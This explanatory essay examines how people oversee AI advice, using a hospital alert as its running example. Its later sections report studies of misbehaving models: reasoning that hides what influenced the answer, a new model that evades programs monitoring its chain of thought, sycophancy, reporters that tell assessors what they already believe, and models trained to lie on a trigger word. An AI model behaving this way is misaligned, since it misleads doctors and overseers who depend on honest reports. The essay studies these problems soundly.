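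Feature attributions rarely let users check whether advice is correct. Highlighted praise at the start of a film review may be genuine even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. An attribution can also expose bad reasoning without showing that the answer is wrong. A clinician who notices that a heat map highlights bone has grounds to distrust the model, but her elderly patient may still have pneumonia, so she must make the diagnosis without the model's help. That may be why the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues gained so little from seeing the flaw in the model's reasoning.

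Many researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they report what produced the output. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important that users can verify the answer. For example, a path through a maze proves there is a way out, even if the software found its answer by another method.

The LSAT result fits the proposal well, because a reader can notice a missing step in a written argument. But Fok and Weld had classed the LSAT explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues as impossible to verify. When Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study, they produced a much smaller gain than the language model's text did. The experts had condensed each explanation to a sentence or two and had written supporting arguments even for wrong answers. How easily a person can check an answer therefore seems to depend on both the question and how the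 explanation is written.

The visual puzzle results are harder to reconcile with the proposal. Each puzzle has a rule and one right answer, so a good explanation should be checkable, yet the written explanations didn't help. Perhaps comparing a description with the pictures took as much effort as solving the puzzle. But that reason is easy to supply after seeing the results, and the proposal explains little if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after learning that it helped. They could avoid this by first measuring how long a separate group takes to check answers with each type of explanation.

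A doctor on the ward can check the readings behind a forecast that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, even though she can't yet check the forecast itself. If the attribution lists 26 breaths a minute and she counts 16, she has found a faulty reading. Checking readings this way is probably the best use of an attribution at the bedside, but none of these experiments measured its value.

Prediction sets may also be more useful when the doctor can check each item. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users of software that identifies plants and animals. One recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, and the other picks from the list at random. With a three-item list and a 90 per cent guarantee, the first would be right about 90 per cent of the time and the second about 30. A doctor with quick tests for infection, heart failure and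 clots would resemble the first user, and one without them might be closer to the second. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which prediction sets made real people more accurate at classifying images.

Most of these studies count a person as relying too much on advice whenever she follows advice that proves wrong. Fok and Weld object that two loan applicants may look identical and receive the same forecast, yet one repays and the other doesn't. They would instead judge reliance by whether the advice was more likely to be right than the person's own judgement. On the first ward, 95 of 135 alerts are false, so the usual measure would count a doctor who treated every flagged patient as relying too much 95 times, even though treating has the better expected result each time. Even Fok and Weld's measure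 leaves out how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case.

### Changing when the advice arrives

Some designers try to make people think before they see the advice, without changing the explanation. The user may have to commit to her own answer first, wait a few seconds, or press a button to see the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested these methods, known as cognitive forcing, in 2021. Miller (2023) reports in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that people accepted wrong advice somewhat less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly. They also liked these designs least.

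Asking for a judgement first may still help people notice unusual cases. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated every price before they learned that a model existed, and those who later saw its weights corrected its errors better than comparable participants in the first two experiments. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiments had different participants. Committing to an answer first may also make people stubborn. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, when people disagreed with the software, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to its answer. This resistance is useful only if confident people tend to be right.

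A stronger measure is to withhold the recommendation. Miller proposes this approach, which he calls evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support. The system would act like his imagined friend Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, rather than Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. In Miller's mock-up for skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. The lesion's colour and occasional bleeding are evidence for one type of skin cancer, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape are evidence against it.

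When Miller described the two friends in a talk, three of more than 100 people in the audience preferred Bluster. He concedes that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with substantial stakes, when users have time to explore the options.

Le and colleagues tested the idea in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high, using one of three displays.

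| | Recommendation, with evidence about it | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error in stated probabilities (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

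Showing evidence on every option reduced agreement with wrong advice by about 21 percentage points and took no measurable extra time. It also increased the rejection of correct advice by about 7 points. This trade-off looks good partly because the software was wrong on half the houses. If the same rates held for software that was right more than about 76 per cent of the time, the wrong rejections caused by the display would outnumber the wrong acceptances it prevented. Showing only the evidence behind the recommendation, without the recommendation itself, did worse because many people couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support. Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that explanations without recommendations improved decisions, but Le and colleagues suggest that the link between explanation and answer was easier to see in that task.

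Kornowicz found no significant improvement from hypothesis-driven support in a preregistered experiment. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person. They could press buttons to see the evidence for and against, but they engaged with it only superficially. The house-price experiment showed the evidence from the start. The tasks differed in other ways too. Still, a busy doctor is unlikely to press extra buttons, so a ward display should probably show the main evidence immediately.

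In the latest comparison, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those given hypothesis-driven support took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The same extra time on each of the first ward's 135 alerts would total about 44 minutes.

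Accuracy was similar, but the errors differed. People who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without software did, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People with hypothesis-driven support kept roughly the same standard as those without software. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it isn't always harmful. Their participants were already cautious, and on a ward where missing an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a well one, a cautious doctor may need to accept weaker evidence. The hospital has to decide which errors it can better tolerate before choosing between the designs.

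### Which displays show what each option would lead to?

Attributions, heat maps and written explanations justify a recommendation, and a counterfactual shows what would change it. A confidence score gives the probability of illness, which is only one part of the comparison between treating and waiting. Asking for the doctor's judgement first or delaying the recommendation adds no information about treating or waiting.

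Miller rates five kinds of decision support by whether they help people identify options, foresee possible outcomes and weigh trade-offs. Only his own proposal gets full marks on all three. By his account, none of the five helps people work out how much the outcomes matter to those affected. The ratings are based on his judgement, and he is generous to his own design on foreseeing outcomes. The options in his mock-up are diagnoses, and evidence for a diagnosis doesn't show what would happen if the doctor treated it. The experiments don't test whether people can foresee outcomes either, because participants judged the prices of houses and apartments, and their errors had no effect on the properties.

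Similar past cases come closer if they record treatments as well as outcomes, and so do models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment. Suppose early treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 40 ill patients whom the alert flags on the first ward, as in the earlier example. The doctor's phone could then show two lines:

- If you wait, about 30 in 100 patients like this will deteriorate.
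- If you treat now, about 7 in 100 will deteriorate, and about 70 in 100 will have had treatment they didn't need.

The first line can come from a silent run of the alert, but the second requires good evidence about the effect of early treatment, preferably from a randomised trial.

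## Can the system itself tell the user what will follow?

A doctor could ask a language model for both of those lines. A language model is a program that learns to write from large amounts of text, and it will readily give a probability for each option and reasons for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from outside medicine, in which a commercial forecasting system was asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Five minutes later the system put the chance at 7 per cent and listed its reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

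An answer like this helps the user foresee what will follow only if the probability is sound and she understands it well enough to act on it. If she wants to combine the probability with her own evidence, the listed reasons must also be the ones that produced it.

### Are the forecasts good?

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting world events, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours building it. The contest covered only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

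Comparisons with selected experts are closer. In spring 2026, Metaculus, the website that runs the cup, compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points lower than the professionals, a gap within the margin of error. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. But nine of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

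In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the market price they were given with each question. A system could therefore score well on those questions by staying close to the market price, which is a good forecast made by others.

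Even with these doubts, the best systems now seem roughly as good as expert humans at forecasting public events a few months ahead. The ward doctor needs probabilities about one patient, and the evidence on those is more mixed. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models to answer 2,000 medical exam questions each and rate their confidence in every answer. Gemini 2.5 got 90.4 per cent right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 88.6 per cent, but Gemini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points, compared with 6 for Claude. The average gap also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. A doctor who had learned to trust a model's confidence in one specialty could be badly misled in another.

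Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, studied a case closer to the ward alert. They gave hospital records to a language model small enough to run on a laptop and asked it to estimate each patient's chance of dying in hospital. The model ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.926, but its average forecast was 31.2 per cent, while only 2.6 per cent of the patients died. A doctor who treated everyone with a forecast above 20 per cent would probably treat far too many people.

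The model had no information about how common death was in that hospital, so its error came mostly from a wrong base rate. Lee and colleagues corrected it by fitting two numbers to past local cases. With 50 cases, the average gap between forecast and outcome fell from 28.6 points to about 3, and the ranking of patients did not change. Fifty admissions would normally include only one or two deaths, so a hospital should have more cases than that before relying on the correction.

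### Forecasting the effect of an action

An accurate forecast can still mislead a doctor who is choosing a treatment, as the asthma records showed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about elections and the economy. It reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than at ordinary ones. That test was about a year old, and experts at the institute expected gradual improvement.

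Forecasts about the effects of actions are hard to score in real life, so Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use a computer strategy game in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, let the game continue, and check the forecasts against the result. They score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about a change of government. It scored 0.165 on questions with similar wording but no real change, so the phrasing alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers call these tests demonstrations, and newer models may do better.

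*CivWorldBench* (2026), which uses another simulated world, similarly finds that some language models misjudge the size of an action's effect even when they get its direction right. Models that forecast from numbers alone have the same problem. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested such models on two physical systems whose controls were set at random, and the effects they predicted were two to five times too small. In *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026), more data made forecasts of shop sales more accurate, but it improved estimates of a price change's effect only where prices had not been set in response to demand. Hospital treatment nearly always depends on the patient's condition, so a hospital can't assume that a model with an excellent forecasting record will also correctly predict what will happen if the patient is treated now.

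### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, the doctor can read it to see what the model has already taken into account.

A hint test checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. The researcher starts with questions that the model answers correctly, then asks them again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the cue almost certainly influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the cue on 10 of those 40, its faithfulness score is 25 per cent. The score excludes the other 60 questions. *CRoS* (2026) also uses questions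 without answer options, so that the model is unlikely to give the suggested answer by chance.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports the best-known test of whether models mention the cues that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the cues was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a complete one.

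*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer models that anyone can download and run, using the same six types of cue, and their scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. When the cue was the user's own opinion, the models mentioned it in 53.9 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer. A doctor who wrote that she suspected sepsis might get back a diagnosis of sepsis, explained by the patient's breathing and white-cell count. If her suspicion had changed the answer, then at that rate the reasoning would fail to mention it nearly half the time.

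The doctor may not see the reasoning, since many products show only the final answer. Young searched for words connected with the cue and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. He suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. In either case, a doctor who reads only the answer will often not learn that the cue influenced it.

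These scores depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hint tests also cover only the influences that researchers plant, so a high score does not show that the model would report other influences, such as the snow in Babushkina's wolf example.

Faithfulness doesn't necessarily improve as models become more capable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers could monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade the programs that read their reasoning. That finding comes largely from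 tests in which researchers instructed the model to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run their internal calculations through the same layers several times and can do more of their work without writing anything down. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until no readable reasoning was left. A hospital that relied on written reasoning would therefore have to repeat its hint tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

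### Does the information reach the user?

The clearest evidence on this comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

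| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | no worse than people using the models |

People who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't, although the models could nearly always name one on their own. Many participants left out symptoms that the model needed. GPT-4o's replies included a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, but they also included other conditions, and participants often didn't pick the right one. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

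Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, so a developer who tested the system only on them would have greatly overestimated how well it worked for people. The three models in the trial are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. A doctor using the system would also know which symptoms to report. But neither the models' exam-style results nor the simulation predicted what happened with real users, so a better exam score on its own is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

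Users can also distort the advice by revealing what they hope to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five leading assistants shifted their answers towards views the user had expressed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed the user's conduct in personal matters about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In the paper's experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

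A model's second opinion is less informative if the model tends to agree with the user. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a patient is ill at 30 per cent, tells a model that she suspects illness, and asks for its assessment. Without being told her suspicion, the model would classify 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of well patients as ill. If her suspicion doesn't affect its answer, its agreement should raise her probability to 77 per cent. If the model simply repeats her suspicion in half of all cases, its agreement should raise the probability only to 41 per cent, and if it always repeats her suspicion, the probability should stay at 30 per cent. The reply is the same in all three cases, so she can't tell from it which one applies. She can avoid some of this problem by asking for the model's assessment before she gives her own.

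### Reports that convince the assessor

Developers usually train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. If people give flattering answers higher ratings, training will tend to produce more flattery. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a deeper version of this problem.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor within the system learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to a human. Most such actions protect the diamond. But a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, and the video would look just as good. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor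 may have to represent the theft in its internal calculations. Information that the system uses but doesn't report is called latent knowledge.

One remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People write down the right answers for cases they understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. The reporter could match them perfectly either by translating the predictor's information about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe.

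| | Camera shows | Report of what the predictor has worked out | Report of what a viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Open theft | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft behind a picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The first two rows can't distinguish the reporters, because both give the same answers. The third row could, but only if the assessor knows about the picture. If she doesn't, she marks "Still there" as correct, and training favours the reporter that tells her what she already believes. Giving her better sensors moves some cases out of the third row but doesn't remove the difficulty, because the second reporter can learn to imitate an assessor with better sensors, and some deception may get past those too.

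In a hospital, the usual finger-clip sensor can show a normal oxygen level in a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning. Suppose a model infers the poisoning from a mention of a faulty boiler and predicts that the patient will collapse. If the doctors who rate the model's reports trust the sensor, they will rate "stable" above "in danger".

Unlike the vault's owner, the hospital could train the model on later outcomes instead of ratings. This would reward the accurate report, because the patient's collapse would show which one was right. But if the doctor treats the patient and he recovers, his recovery doesn't show whether he needed the treatment, and a model can give whichever account she finds convincing.

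The argument shows that rewarding convincing reports does not guarantee honest ones, but it doesn't show that real training produces a reporter that imitates a human viewer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately looked for the worst case, and for each remedy they considered, they described a situation in which it would fail. Favouring the simpler reporter, for example, would fail in the vault if imitating a human viewer were simpler than translating everything the predictor represents.

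Experiments are more encouraging in easier cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then fitted a simple statistical test to the models' internal activity on questions without Bob. On questions with Bob, the best version of the test recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful performance. But the researchers had created the falsehood themselves and had the right answers to check against.

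### Can a second model expose bad advice?

The main response to this difficulty is to help the assessor. A second model can criticise the advice, or two models can argue for opposite answers while a person judges, a method called debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In the vault example, the opposing model could point out that something moved in front of the camera at 2 a.m., and the owner could go and look.

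*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debating models could read and quote the stories, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

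The confirmed quotations probably account for much of the gain, since they gave judges something to check, as Fok and Weld recommend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate helped model judges more than a single adviser who might be arguing for either side did. But compared with answering unaided, debate helped reliably only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed.

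In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions about which people already hold strong views. Human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate after an AI debate than after talking to one AI adviser. Judges who began with sceptical views also improved, but by less than those with mainstream views.

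Criticising a single answer takes less work than a full debate. OpenAI trained a model to find errors in computer code, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that reviewers preferred its comments to those of paid human checkers in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported errors that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

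A critic model would be most useful to a doctor when she can check its findings. For example, it might flag that a reassuring oxygen level doesn't rule out carbon monoxide poisoning, which she could check with a blood test. If two models give different predictions about whether the patient would recover without treatment, she has nothing comparable to check and may favor the better-written argument. A second copy of the same model is also likely to miss what the first one missed, so a hospital would probably gain more from a critic trained by a different developer on different data.

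## Can human oversight catch advice that would end badly?

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop a system in use. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices rely on it heavily, and the EU's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. People usually assume that the person making the decision will notice when software gives bad advice and do something else. This helps only if she can tell bad advice from good often enough for her corrections to outweigh her own mistakes.

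On the first imaginary ward, treating all 135 flagged patients has a net benefit of 65. A doctor who reviewed the alerts without error would treat only the 40 who are ill and raise this to 160. But if she rejected half of the false alerts and 30 per cent of the correct ones, the net benefit would be 64.5, slightly less than with no review. If she rejected 30 per cent of the alerts at random, it would fall to about 46. With these values, review helps only if the doctor rejects false alerts at more than about 1.7 times the rate at which she rejects correct ones. Review can't help the 10 ill patients who never triggered an alert.

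### What automation does to the person in charge

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people may be badly placed to oversee automated systems, drawing mainly on factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice because the machine does the routine work.

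Physical skills deteriorate without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it and seeing the results. They also need to know what it is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were depending on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

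Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge noted that making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator also faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

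Bainbridge's argument only partly fits the ward alert. The doctor still treats patients herself, so she keeps that skill, and with 95 false alerts out of 135 she gets plenty of practice at disagreeing with the software. She is more likely to lose the habit of noticing, without a prompt, that a patient is getting worse. Of the 865 patients without an alert, 10 are ill, so she would have to examine about 87 of them to find one. A better alert would miss fewer patients, so she would find one even less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

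A colonoscopy study provides some evidence of this kind of loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648.

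The researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without exposure to the software, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may find less. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to build, so the doctors may instead have begun to look less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. If so, they might recover quickly, but patients examined without the software would be at risk in the meantime.

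Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A hospital could ask doctors to name the patients who worry them most before they see the risk groups. The doctors would keep practising, no patient would go without an alert, and the hospital could compare the doctors' choices with what happened later. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

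### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which means she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which means she knows enough about her situation to see the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on any available action and carry it out. And she needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

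Suppose the ward alert sends its message at 3 a.m. to a doctor who is covering several wards.

| Condition | What the night doctor needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A treatment she can start or stop | The patient needs intensive care, but there is no bed and she can't move anyone |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the patient, the alert and the likely result of treating or waiting | She has never met the patient, and her phone shows only "high risk" |
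| Self-control | The ability to concentrate and act on her decision | She has been awake for 20 hours |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to do what is best for the patient, with due regard for others | She treats because rejecting an alert means writing a report |

People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that if they have to file a report whenever they override the software, they may stop overriding it. A hospital could try to avoid this by asking for the same short note whether or not the doctor followed the alert.

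Conflicting roles can also distort intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring and also pick the candidates the software ranks highest. The night doctor has a similar conflict if the hospital expects her to check alerts carefully and to keep intensive-care beds free.

These conditions help a hospital find out why oversight is failing. For example, more authority won't help a doctor who lacks information, and a better display won't help one who is too tired to read it. But the conditions don't show how to meet the hardest one, epistemic access, which requires the doctor to know which action would reduce the risk. That is the foresight she was missing in the first place. Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because the answer varies with the context. A hospital therefore needs evidence about how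 well people perform in practice.

### People, software and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system. Because the tasks used different scales, the paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

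| Combination compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
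| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The first row matters when a doctor has to make the decision anyway, and it suggests that software will usually help her. If the software could safely act alone, the second row matters instead, and it suggests that adding a person often makes the result worse. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, which is how most organisations arrange oversight.

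The experiments varied greatly, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better performer after seeing the results. In a small experiment, that performer may have come out ahead partly by luck, which would make the combination look slightly worse than it was. Each experiment also scored errors in its own way, which may not reflect how much harm they would do in a hospital.

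Combinations of people and software did best when the people were better than the software. In one set of experiments, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the software with 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent. In a bird identification task with the same design and software that was also 73 per cent accurate, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the software's help.

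Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. It's also possible that people and software recognised birds by different features and so made different mistakes, while people had little to add on hotel reviews. For the ward, either explanation means that a doctor who knows the patient well is a more useful reviewer than a newly arrived doctor with the same authority.

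Confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference to the pooled results. Vaccaro and colleagues think it may work better to give software only the parts of a task it does best, but just three of the experiments had divided the work in advance. The average result of those three was positive (+0.22), but the margin of error was too wide to be conclusive. The breast-screening arrangement Buijsman describes, in which a radiologist and software read each mammogram separately, is a practical example of divided work that did well.

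The pooled experiments predate most work with current language models, but later results are similarly mixed. In the Oxford trial, people using a language model named relevant medical conditions far less often than the model did alone. In the law-test experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who read a newer model's explanations did better than the model. As software improves, though, it will outperform people on more tasks, and human review has tended to lower accuracy on such tasks.

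### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Average results can hide what happens when the advice is wrong, so some researchers insert errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint on a randomised trial in Pakistan, in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received only sound advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

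Doctors given sound advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so such training was not enough to prevent flawed advice from impairing their reasoning.

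The trial doesn't show how these doctors would have done without any advice, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor could check at the bedside. The errors were also far more common than a hospital would accept. Doctors who met frequent errors might learn to be suspicious, while those who had seen hundreds of good answers might stop checking. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw deliberately biased predictions also became less accurate than they were without help, which suggests the danger isn't limited to language models or to one group of doctors.

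### Judges with risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment tool used in dozens of US jurisdictions, estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a local formula turns its scores into a recommendation. Because the tool isn't opaque, the experiment tests whether people can oversee advice even when they can see what it is based on.

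*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in the county. The judge saw the assessment in randomly selected cases and decided the rest without it. The researchers counted two kinds of error: demanding bail from someone who would not have been rearrested if released, and releasing someone who was then rearrested.

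Researchers can't directly observe which people required to post bail would otherwise have been rearrested, because nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. But if cases are randomly assigned to be judged with or without the assessment, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 120 of those released without the assessment are rearrested, compared with 100 of those released with it. Because the groups are alike apart from chance, the assessment must have led the judge to demand bail from about 20 more people who would otherwise have been rearrested.

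The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made errors at about the same rate. The researchers also found no sign that the judge's overrides were reliably correct. Following the assessment automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail orders. The evidence favours the judge over the assessment if one considers an unnecessary bail order at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in rearrest.

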